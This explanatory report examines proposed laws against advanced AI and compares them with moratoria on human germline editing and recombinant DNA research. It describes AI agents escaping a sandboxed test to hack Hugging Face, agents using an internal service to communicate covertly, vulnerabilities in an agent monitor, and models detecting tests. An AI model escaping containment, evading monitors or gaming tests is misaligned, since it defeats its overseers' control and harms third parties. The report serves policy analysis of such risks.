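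The declaration's rule is much narrower than ControlAI's. According to METR, in October 2026 no AI system at Anthropic could do the whole job without people, so the rule would not make the company's current work illegal. Automated safety research could continue as long as people chose the problems or could stop the agents. The declaration would even allow fully automated self-improvement if the developer could monitor and halt it.

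But it would be easy to evade. A company could have one employee approve everything and argue that the process was not fully automated. It could also install a monitoring system that didn't work well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents. OpenAI fixed the ones that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. A law based on the Rome Declaration would therefore need to require regular tests of the monitoring and the off switch.

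A law could instead limit the amount of AI research that machines do, for example to one agent-workday for each human workday. OpenAI already calculates this ratio, so a limit would be fairly easy to define. A one-to-one limit would have required the company to cut its agents' research by about two-thirds in August 2026.

A company could stay under a limit on agents' hours and still speed up its research every year, because a better model can do more in an hour. It could also hire more people, or label research as product development. A limit on the computing that agents use would be harder to game, but it would have to cover every model. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI found that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A cap on only the most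 advanced models could similarly shift research to slightly older ones.

Lawmakers could also limit the result, by forbidding AI from speeding up progress beyond some multiple of its old rate. METR's work suggests that nobody can measure this well enough for a criminal trial. If the legal limit were twice the old rate, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would leave a jury unable to tell whether Anthropic had broken it. Even specialists with access to a company's data can disagree about such a line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that measurement may get harder still.

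Any of these caps would also slow safety research unless the regulator set aside a separate allowance for it. The allowance could be small, since Anthropic's agents needed only 800 hours.

One possible rule would let a company use AI for as much research as it liked, but a person would have to approve each new model before it helped build the next. ControlAI's British draft is stricter, requiring approval before each material stage of the research. Khanna's bill would give the decision to a federal agency.

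"Generation" is imprecise, because developers update their models often and could spread a large improvement over many small updates. A clearer rule would forbid any newly trained model from doing AI research until someone had approved it, and would count small updates together. This would cover models that a company uses only internally, and safety researchers could keep working with older, approved models while they waited.

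The bigger risk is that approval becomes a formality. People who have to approve a model they don't understand may rely on a report written by another model. This is a natural step, because AI review can be very useful. Anthropic already has Claude check proposed changes to its code, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But if an earlier model had the same hidden flaw as its successor, it might not report the flaw. The rule would be stronger if the people approving a model ran some tests that no AI system had designed.

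A law that required only human approval of a model would change little at OpenAI, where people already decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, and research has accelerated anyway. To slow the cycle, the law would have to give the decision to someone outside the company and allow enough time to test the model properly.

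## What would count as an unbounded AI system?

Outside examiners with enough time to test a model would still need a standard for passing or failing it. ControlAI's condition against unbounded AIs is one that doesn't depend on comparing AI with people. Under this condition, a system would be illegal if its developer couldn't justify firm limits on it in advance, even if nobody had seen it do anything dangerous.

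### From a chess program to an agent on the internet

A chess program takes a position and outputs a move, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject anything that isn't a legal move. Its programmers often can't predict which move it will choose, especially if it plays better than they do, but they know it will only output chess moves. *Keep the Future Human*, a longer essay by Aguirre that followed *Close the Gates*, describes narrow AI as having a scope and behavior that people can predict, though they can't always predict its results.

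AlphaFold is far more complicated, but its output is just as limited because it produces only protein structures. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that a developer might not be 100% certain about such a system but could give a very confident estimate. The limit applies to the system, not its users, since a chemist could still use a predicted structure in work on a toxin.

A regulator can learn almost nothing about a general agent with internet access from the form of its output. The agent also produces only text, in a sense, but the software around it turns that text into web searches, purchases, messages and running programs. The agent's range of abilities is also hard to predict. Aguirre points out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 just to generate text accurately, and that it developed many abilities its trainers didn't foresee. The training text came from many tasks, and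 a model has to learn something about those tasks to predict the text well.

Miotti disagreed when the podcast's interviewer suggested that "unbounded" simply meant "general". He thought developers could in principle bound general systems, though nobody had done it, and he expected it to be very hard for a full superintelligence. A developer would need a convincing argument about each "capability of concern", rather than a list of everything a model can do. Each jurisdiction could choose which capabilities were of concern.

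### What a developer would have to show

This rule reverses the burden of proof. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes companies' commitments to halt deployment if a dangerous capability emerges before they have suitable safeguards. Under those policies, a company can carry on if its tests are inconclusive, whereas under ControlAI's rule the system would remain illegal. Governments already treat new medicines this way, although they let drug companies run trials first.

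*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for writing the kind of safety case that ControlAI's policy brief requires, describes four types of argument:

- Inability: the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system has the ability but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
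- Deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

Only the first resembles an engineer's calculation of how much weight a bridge can carry. But ControlAI's brief is looser than the phrase "no unbounded AIs" suggests, because the developer has to argue only that the AI "won't use" the dangerous capabilities. A company could concede that its model is able to give instructions for making a nerve agent and argue that it never would. Worse, the American version says that companies should not develop or deploy AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which taken literally would permit only the systems that have no such case. This is obviously a slip, but a legislator copying the sentence would have to fix it.

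Testing alone can't prove that an AI system is unable to do something. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1 unexpected capabilities* gives the example of a developer who wants to prove that a model can't lie. If the model lies once in 100 tests, that is strong evidence that it can. If it never lies, the developer has learned only about those 100 situations.

A model that lied 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without a lie, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. So 100 clean tests justify 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3%. In a product with a million conversations a day, that would allow up to 30,000 lies a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests. These figures hold only if the tests are a random sample of real use, but some users deliberately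 look for weaknesses, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

An argument based on how the developer built the model, such as Miotti's example of training without any chemistry, would be more convincing. *Bounded AI might be viable* makes a general case for limiting systems through how they are built. Developers would make a system capable enough in some respects to be useful, but too weak in others to combine its abilities dangerously. The limits would have to hold even if the system was scheming against the people who set them. Keeping selected abilities weak is difficult because, as Aguirre notes in *Close the Gates*, strengthening one ability often significantly strengthens others.

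### Could today's general models pass?

If the law required proof that a system can't do certain things, probably no leading general model could pass. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports using safety cases but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes an approach that largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. The approach assumes that existing techniques can probably make early human-level systems safe under ideal conditions, but that nobody will be able to reliably predict whether a particular attempt will work. A regulator could not accept this as proof of a bound, though it may be a sensible way to run a research program.

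A strict rule would therefore remove a lot of everyday software. Chatbots, coding assistants and search engine summaries mostly run on general models, and their developers would have to withdraw them or replace them with something weaker. Spam filters, route planners and programs that read medical scans could stay. Some small language models might also pass because they are too poor at biology or hacking to help anyone with either.

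Under the looser "won't use" wording, a company could offer its refusal training and monitoring as evidence, and many current products might remain legal. The rule would permit much the same things as companies' own policies, except that an outside regulator would judge the evidence and could reject it. Legislators would have to choose between the two wordings, and their choice could determine whether ChatGPT is banned.

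*Critique of The Narrow Path* calls this condition reasonable but proposes a less burdensome set of rules centered on "control evaluations", which test whether the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model tried to get past them. Under these rules, a powerful general model could be legal as long as its developer could contain it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was meant to have no internet access and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to its technical report on the incident, it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service.

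OpenAI says the models' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes an agent that "ran amok". But *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who says the agent did what OpenAI asked and found a way to cheat. Woodward's account is more consistent with OpenAI's, but a law on bounded systems would treat rebellion and cheating alike, because in either case the agents went past a limit OpenAI had relied on.

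There had been earlier signs that the limit was weak. In May, agents used the same internal service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. A safety case written in April could have looked sound at the time and been wrong by June. A law would therefore be more useful if it required developers to stop and justify their limits again whenever a model did something the safety case had ruled out.

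ControlAI's brief would have covered the unreleased research model because it also applies during development. But OpenAI ran the tests to find out how capable its models were, so a regulator who required proof of their limits beforehand would be asking for information the tests were meant to provide. One solution would be to make developers assume the worst about a model's capabilities during testing. They would have to justify their containment measures before the tests and their claims about the model's limits before release.

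OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe, though it had also expected its test environment to contain them. If OpenAI is right about the guardrails, the incident is weaker evidence about released products than about laboratories.

The company concluded that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. But a model that is very good at finding software flaws could defeat both for the same reason, and the second safeguard would then add much less protection than if the failures were unrelated.

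### Two other places to draw the line

Aguirre would look for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, the combination that worries him most in *Keep the Future Human*. He regards a system with only one of these traits as the least problematic kind of "Tool AI". An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and not autonomous, and the Go program AlphaGo is superhuman but narrow and easy to control.

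Under his proposal, anyone who created or operated a system with all three traits would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm it caused even if they had been careful. An international agency would manage his cap on computation, lowering it as algorithms improved or raising it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. The cap is much easier to apply than the combination test, because nobody has specified how much autonomy counts as high, and deciding whether a system is "intelligent" raises the same difficulties of comparing machines with people.

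Bengio would remove just one of the traits, the pursuit of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead. One part of the system would produce theories to explain data, and another would use the theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

Such a system might pick up goals from the human writing it learns from. The proposed training method is meant to prevent this by separating facts about the world from records of what people have said. If a text contains the sentence "I must not let them switch me off", the system would treat it as evidence that somebody wrote those words, and would try to explain why. Bengio argues that a system trained only to make accurate predictions could predict what an agent would do without becoming one. A real network would only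 approximate the ideal predictor in his argument, and how closely is an open question.

Bengio and his colleagues hope to persuade developers and policymakers to prefer this path. They have not drafted a ban, but a legislature could turn the idea into a rule that permits only non-agentic AI. The table compares such a rule with the other two, as if each were the only one in force.

| System | ControlAI's rule on bounds | Aguirre's combination test | Only non-agentic AI |
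|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| An autonomous agent that is superhuman at hacking and can do nothing else | Illegal if hacking is a capability of concern | Not barred, because it isn't general | Illegal |
| A modest general agent that books travel, with an accepted safety case | Legal | Legal, because it isn't highly capable | Illegal |
| A system that answers questions better than any scientist but can't act | Illegal unless the developer can bound its dangerous knowledge | Not barred, because it isn't autonomous | Legal |

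The last system shows the main weakness of relying on non-agentic AI. It might never act against anyone, yet it could tell a terrorist how to make a virus more contagious. ControlAI's rule covers that kind of misuse, but it might also forbid the system that would be most useful to medical researchers. Aguirre's test is well suited to the fear of losing control, but it would leave the hacking agent to other laws.

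### When someone adds tools

One objection to all these rules is that a harmless model can become an agent after a regulator has approved it. Pesce points out in *Turing Police* that a "harness", the software that connects a model to tools and runs it repeatedly, can greatly increase what even a limited model can do. He suggests that, with the right harness, Google's Gemma 4 might come close to a much more powerful model. If regulators took account of this, they might need to vet nearly every serious use of AI, and Pesce thinks the cost could outweigh the savings in many fields.

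Aguirre's own forecasts support the objection. In 2024, he gave a 90% chance that AI would reach human-level agency by combining current models with other known techniques, and a 5% chance that it would do so by simply making the models larger. The objection also applies to non-agentic AI. A short program could query Bengio's predictor for the email most likely to make a clerk pay a false invoice, send that email, feed the reply back to the predictor and query it again. The predictor would have no goal, but the two together would act like an agent.

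One reply is to regulate the whole system instead of the model. ControlAI's application licence is meant to do this, and the American brief would also make developers declare each application's purpose and sector. Automatic approval for minor additions would reduce the burden Pesce predicts, but someone would still have to decide which additions are minor, and a simple loop can matter more than it seems.

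Regulators could also require the original developer to test a model with the best tools available and leave a margin for better ones. Approval could expire after a year or so, because the tools will keep improving. This might work reasonably well for a model that customers use through a company's servers, because the company can watch for dangerous uses and cut them off. Nobody can do that once the weights are public. The safety case for an open model would have to cover every tool that anyone might attach to it, so a strict rule on bounds would probably end the open release of capable general models long before it ended hosted chatbots.

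Bengio and his colleagues instead propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the chance was too high. This could make a legitimate company's agents safer, but a person who wanted a dangerous agent would leave the guardrail out.

Narrow systems are much less vulnerable to this problem. If AlphaFold were connected to a web browser, it would still produce only protein structures, and any planning would have to come from another program.

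## What do the moratoria on human germline editing show?

Some supporters of AI bans argue that scientists have held back human germline editing, in reply to the common objection that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations can inherit the change. A footnote to the 2023 pause letter lists it among the technologies that society has paused. Aguirre also uses it as a precedent, alongside human cloning and advanced bioweapons.

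Most countries with a policy on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A Chinese scientist did it anyway in 2018, and the public found out only after the babies were born.

### What the rules restrict, and why

Gene editing itself is legal and increasingly common. The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen point, and scientists try to make the cell rewrite the sequence there as it repairs the cut. Doctors use it on somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so the patient's children are unlikely to inherit a mistake. The US approved its first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

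Germline editing happens much earlier than somatic gene therapy. A scientist would typically inject CRISPR into an egg during in vitro fertilization (IVF), hoping to correct a gene in every cell of the future child, including the child's own eggs or sperm. Somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, but Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand.

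The hardest safety problem is checking the result. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place or edits only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of the cells carried a harmful edit and the clinic tested five at random, it would miss the problem 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Newer methods make fewer mistakes, though a clinic still couldn't test every cell in an embryo. In one study of somatic cells, fewer than one edit in 500 had an unintended insertion or deletion.

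Few people need germline editing for medical reasons. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. Editing would matter most to couples whose every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa could have thousands of such couples because of sickle cell disease.

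### The first rules

The oldest international rule is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine. It allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes and only if the aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants" (Global Health and Human Rights Database). Most European Union countries have ratified the treaty, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). Germany and the United Kingdom have not, but both ban heritable editing under their own laws (*European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, by the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society).

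Whether someone violates Article 13 depends on what they are trying to do. A doctor whose cancer treatment happens to damage a patient's sperm doesn't violate it. This test of intent works well for embryos, because nobody edits one and places it in a womb by accident. It would work less well for AI, because developers often discover that their systems have abilities they never aimed for.

The treaty came into force in 1999, more than a decade before CRISPR became a gene-editing tool, so Europe had a ban before anyone had a business to protect. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 after CRISPR arrived and concluded in June 2021 that the conditions for changing it "were not met", according to a text republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The Council later clarified how the article applies to research, as it explains in *Genome editing technologies*.

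Scientists began calling for limits of their own in 2015, when they heard that papers on edited human embryos might soon appear. Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-therapy company and chaired the industry's Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and several co-authors proposed a voluntary moratorium. One reason, according to Medical Brief's *'Don't edit the human germ line' call*, was their fear that a public backlash would delay treatments already in clinical trials. By January 2016, scientists had used CRISPR on nonviable human embryos at least once, according to Bio-IT World's *How the World's Governments Have Regulated Human Genome Editing* (2016).

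In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit in Washington concluded that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research in the meantime. The 2025 superintelligence statement sets very similar conditions, but it calls for a prohibition on development itself.

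### A ban inside a spending bill

In the same month as the summit, Congress added a condition to a spending bill, called a rider, that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering clinical trials with edited embryos. According to Advisory Board (2019), the rider also covers "three-parent" IVF, in which an embryo gets a small amount of DNA from a second woman. So the scope of even this ban is disputed, though it seems easy to define.

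The rider, Section 734 of the US Congress's *119th Congress Public Law 37*, enacted in November 2025, bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for a germline-editing trial. The government must treat the application as though it never arrived. A US drug trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects, but that period never starts for an application that legally hasn't been received.

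This was a cheap way to create a ban, because companies already needed permission for clinical trials and Congress only had to block it. It is also fragile, since Congress has to renew the rider with each year's spending. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it two weeks later with support from both parties, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*

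The House again included the rider in the 2027 spending bill it passed on June 4, 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). Congress had not finished the 2027 budget by the autumn, and a stopgap bill keeps agencies open only through December 11 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). Stopgaps normally carry existing conditions forward.

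### He Jiankui's edited babies

On November 26, 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. HIV resistance was a poor choice for the first use of germline editing, because clinics already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children.

He Jiankui "secretly engineered" the births, according to NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025). Chinese investigators later found that he had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists knew something about his plans before the announcement, but none warned the public. A third edited child was born in 2019.

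Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos, but the criminal code did not specifically mention it. A court instead convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later amended its criminal code to ban implanting edited or cloned embryos, as reported in BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

Scientists disagreed about how to respond to the case. In March 2019, Eric Lander and colleagues from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. The proposal covered only edits to "make genetically modified children", as quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, strongly backed it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*,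 but other researchers did not want a formal moratorium.

Lander's group proposed that all countries forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years, showed that the use was justified and established broad consensus among its own people. The proposal was more precise about who would decide, and what they would have to do first, than the 2025 superintelligence statement. It would also have let each country leave the moratorium separately. That is tolerable if the main risk is to the children born there, but a country that lifted a ban on superintelligence could endanger everyone else.

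No binding global agreement followed. By July 2019, a Russian scientist wanted to repeat the experiment, according to Nerlich and Rosemann (2019). No birth from that plan has become public.

Scientific bodies kept advising against clinical use. In 2020, the US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a way to confirm, before implantation, that every cell of an embryo had the right edit. The organizers of a 2023 summit in London concluded that heritable editing was not yet known to be safe and that the public debate about it was unfinished.

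### What 106 countries' policies allow

The best count of national rules is from Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They looked for laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They classified each country's policy on laboratory research separately from its policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

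| Policy in the 96 countries | Laboratory research on edited embryos | Starting a pregnancy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 23, including 4 with exceptions | 75, including 5 with exceptions |
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| No specific policy, or an unclear one | 62 | 21 |

Far more countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo than forbid editing embryos for research. But not all 75 would imprison an offender, because the survey counts guidelines as well as laws. Japan's guidelines, for instance, carried no penalties at the time, and China's did not stop He Jiankui from starting pregnancies with edited embryos.

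Some of the classifications required judgment, and the survey soon drew a published challenge. In their *Response to Levrier* (2021), Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn said they had classified what the documents permitted, without trying to predict how courts or legislatures might change the rules. Darnovsky and Hasson worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, so the survey team's conclusions warrant a little more caution than its counts.

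The group argues in *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that the near-consensus could make a global agreement possible. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021), a review in a genetics journal, finds that countries agree for now but will probably diverge if the procedure proves safe and effective. The survey can't show whether the agreement would last, because it recorded what countries forbade when hardly anyone thought the technology was ready.

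### Companies test the limits

In August 2025, NPR (2025) reported on Manhattan Project, a startup founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie and the first company to announce plans to create gene-edited babies. Two other startups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, also took an interest in embryo editing that year.

Tie's company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. She then launched Origin Genomics, which promised in a press release to work only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. By September, the company was testing its technology on cells in New York, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. The Center for Genetics and Society says in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal prohibition.

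Others have considered working abroad. Undark cites a report that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in a foreign country and said that, with good funding, "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months.

Most of the gene-therapy industry wants to wait much longer. On May 27, 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies called for a ten-year global moratorium (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses and the lack of ethical agreement, according to ISCT (2025), one of the two societies. They expected the necessary research to take "much more than a decade".

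The three groups repeated their position that November because of the new companies, as ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) explains. Smith and Hunt restated the case the following August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

Laboratory work has continued. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) describes an experiment in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Some scientists are also privately becoming more open to germline editing, according to a journalist's column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

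Japan tightened its rules in response to the prospect of edited babies. Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025) describes the old guidelines, which forbade implantation but set no punishment. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that on July 17, 2026, parliament passed a law that punishes implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal with up to ten years in prison. Basic research stays legal, but scientists must submit a plan and wait 60 days before they start, and the government can order changes or stop the work.

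### Why so few people have crossed the line

The restriction has been fairly easy for scientists to accept because it mostly applies to the last step, starting a pregnancy. In many countries, a biologist can still edit an embryo, study it for a few days and publish the results. This preserves most of the scientific value of the work, so the people best able to break the rule have little reason to oppose it.

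A scientist who did want to break a moratorium would need someone to collect eggs, an IVF clinic to transfer the embryo, and a woman to carry the pregnancy. Clinics depend on medical licences, and researchers depend on universities, funders and journals. *Human Gene Editing*, a book chapter on the policies, includes professional organizations and funding agencies among the bodies that have made rules. Patents are another barrier. The Broad Institute licenses several CRISPR technologies, and its written licences forbid using them for human germline editing, though nonprofit institutions don't need a written licence for internal research.

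Low demand has probably helped as much as any of these controls. If a ban denies a treatment to a dozen American families a year, most of whom could adopt or use a donor, few voters will notice. Berry argued at Berkeley that the real market was enhancement, such as making children taller or smarter. That market could be much larger, but experts doubt that editing would work well for traits like intelligence, which depend on many genes and on upbringing. If the technology improved enough to satisfy that demand, the ban would be harder to maintain than it has been so far.

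A birth is also a discrete event, so a court can establish whether a child was born with edited DNA, whereas it might struggle to say when an AI system became superintelligent. But an edited baby looks like any other baby. The world learned about the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition, and someone who didn't might have kept them secret.

### Did the ban hold?

There is a strong case that the moratoria worked. Three children are publicly known to have been born from edited embryos, all through one scientist's work, although thousands of laboratories can use CRISPR and IVF is routine. The scientist went to prison, and his country strengthened its law. Companies that became interested in 2025 had to discuss changing the rules or going abroad because they couldn't just open a clinic in New York.

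Critics can reply that the rules failed almost as soon as someone had the ability and the will to break them. The births came about three years after the first published experiments in editing human embryos, and ethics committees, the clinic and foreign colleagues all had a chance to prevent them. The figure of three includes only known births.

Both descriptions are accurate. The rules helped keep embryo editing from becoming a regular practice, but they didn't prevent the first attempt or reveal it in time. This is a respectable record for embryo editing. The children may face health risks that nobody can yet measure and that their descendants may inherit, but other people had time to respond. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that the first attempt could leave nobody able to respond, so a rule with the same record could fail completely by their standard.

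### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute use the comparison to argue that a technology isn't inevitable just because people can build it. The germline case supports that claim, but it is much weaker evidence that governments could hold back AI, as the main differences between the two cases suggest.

| Feature | Embryo editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
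| Forbidden act | Usually, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Building a system whose abilities may be hard to measure |
| Equipment | A small laboratory and an IVF clinic | Tens of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model |
| Existing controls | Clinical trials and medical licences | Few comparable controls on training |
| Early demand | A small number of medical cases | Businesses and consumers already rely on general models |
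| Advantage to a rival | Uncertain, and a child takes years to grow up | Possibly quick, in science, business and war |
| Possible harm from one breach | To one child and his or her descendants | To everyone, if supporters of a ban are right |

The equipment required is the only feature that clearly makes an AI ban easier to enforce than a ban on germline editing. A few skilled people can edit an embryo in an ordinary-looking laboratory, but a company that trains a leading model from scratch needs a large data center. Inspectors could look for such data centers, at least until better methods made smaller projects dangerous.

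The biggest difference between germline editing and AI is when the danger begins. An edited embryo in a dish can't harm the public, so legislators can permit almost all the research and still stop the act they fear. An AI system may be dangerous before anyone releases it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test. Under the germline approach, OpenAI could have built and tested those models freely and needed permission only to sell them. An AI ban has to apply earlier to prevent an accident in the laboratory, so it restricts much more research.

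Banning only the last step also creates a problem for supporters of a permanent ban, because legal research on embryos makes editing more accurate, which weakens the safety argument for the ban. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organize all three international summits, told Undark that the technology was "definitely getting there". Similarly, if AI companies could develop every component of superintelligence and were forbidden only to combine them, they could reduce the time they would need to finish the system once they decided to break the rule.

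The two industries also have different interests. Gene-therapy companies make money from treating somatic cells, and a scandal over designer babies could damage their business, as Lanphier warned. Cheap embryo editing might eventually compete with their treatments. They therefore have both commercial and ethical reasons to support a moratorium. The leading AI companies, by contrast, would have to give up the systems they are trying to build under a ban. Some makers of narrow AI might benefit from a ban on general systems, but they have much less influence over frontier research.

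Marcus's fear that a ban by one country would guarantee that the United States falls behind has little force for embryo editing, because no government can point to an edited population that gives its rival an advantage. A supporter could answer that genetic enhancement might be valuable to a country in the long run, and that governments have still left it alone. This is a fair point, but it would be stronger if anyone had shown that enhancement works. So far governments have had to give up only a possibility, whereas with AI they would have to give up systems whose value they can already see.

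Some people want to relax the limits on embryos because of AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, told Undark that AI would probably destroy the world. He hopes that genetic engineering could produce a more intelligent generation that is more likely to prevent this.

### Who decides when to lift a moratorium?

The germline debate also shows how people might argue over ending an AI moratorium. Experts disagree about how close embryo editing is to being safe. The fertility specialist Paula Amato said in June 2025 that it was three to five years from clinical use, weeks after the three societies had said the research would take much more than a decade. In October, Amato became an adviser to Preventive. That doesn't make her wrong, but experts judging the safety of superintelligence could have the same conflict of interest.

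Public support is no easier to establish. Undark describes a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease present at birth. Berry and the Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong, who later invested in Preventive, have both presented Pew results of this kind. But in the 2020 survey, majorities in 16 of the countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The treatment depends on that research, so a government could use the survey to justify either lifting the ban or extending it to laboratory research.

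## Have other bans on research and technology held?

People debating bans on AI research cite precedents besides embryo editing. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974, many countries forbid human cloning, and a treaty outlaws biological weapons. More recently, the US government has stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses, and scientists have urged one another not to build "mirror" bacteria. The results have varied. The 1974 pause ended within a year, much as planned. The Soviet Union secretly broke the weapons treaty for well over a decade.

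### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They usually copied the new molecules inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. The biochemist Paul Berg put off his work with DNA from a tumour virus because he couldn't be sure it was safe. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were planning the same kind of experiment.

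In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories acknowledged that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

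Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light. Complying was also fairly easy. The pause covered a short list of experiments, and the scientists who had developed the technique signed the letter themselves.

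About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These ranged from lab coats to airlocks and showers. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

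The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the lab. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH funded most of the research and could withhold its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

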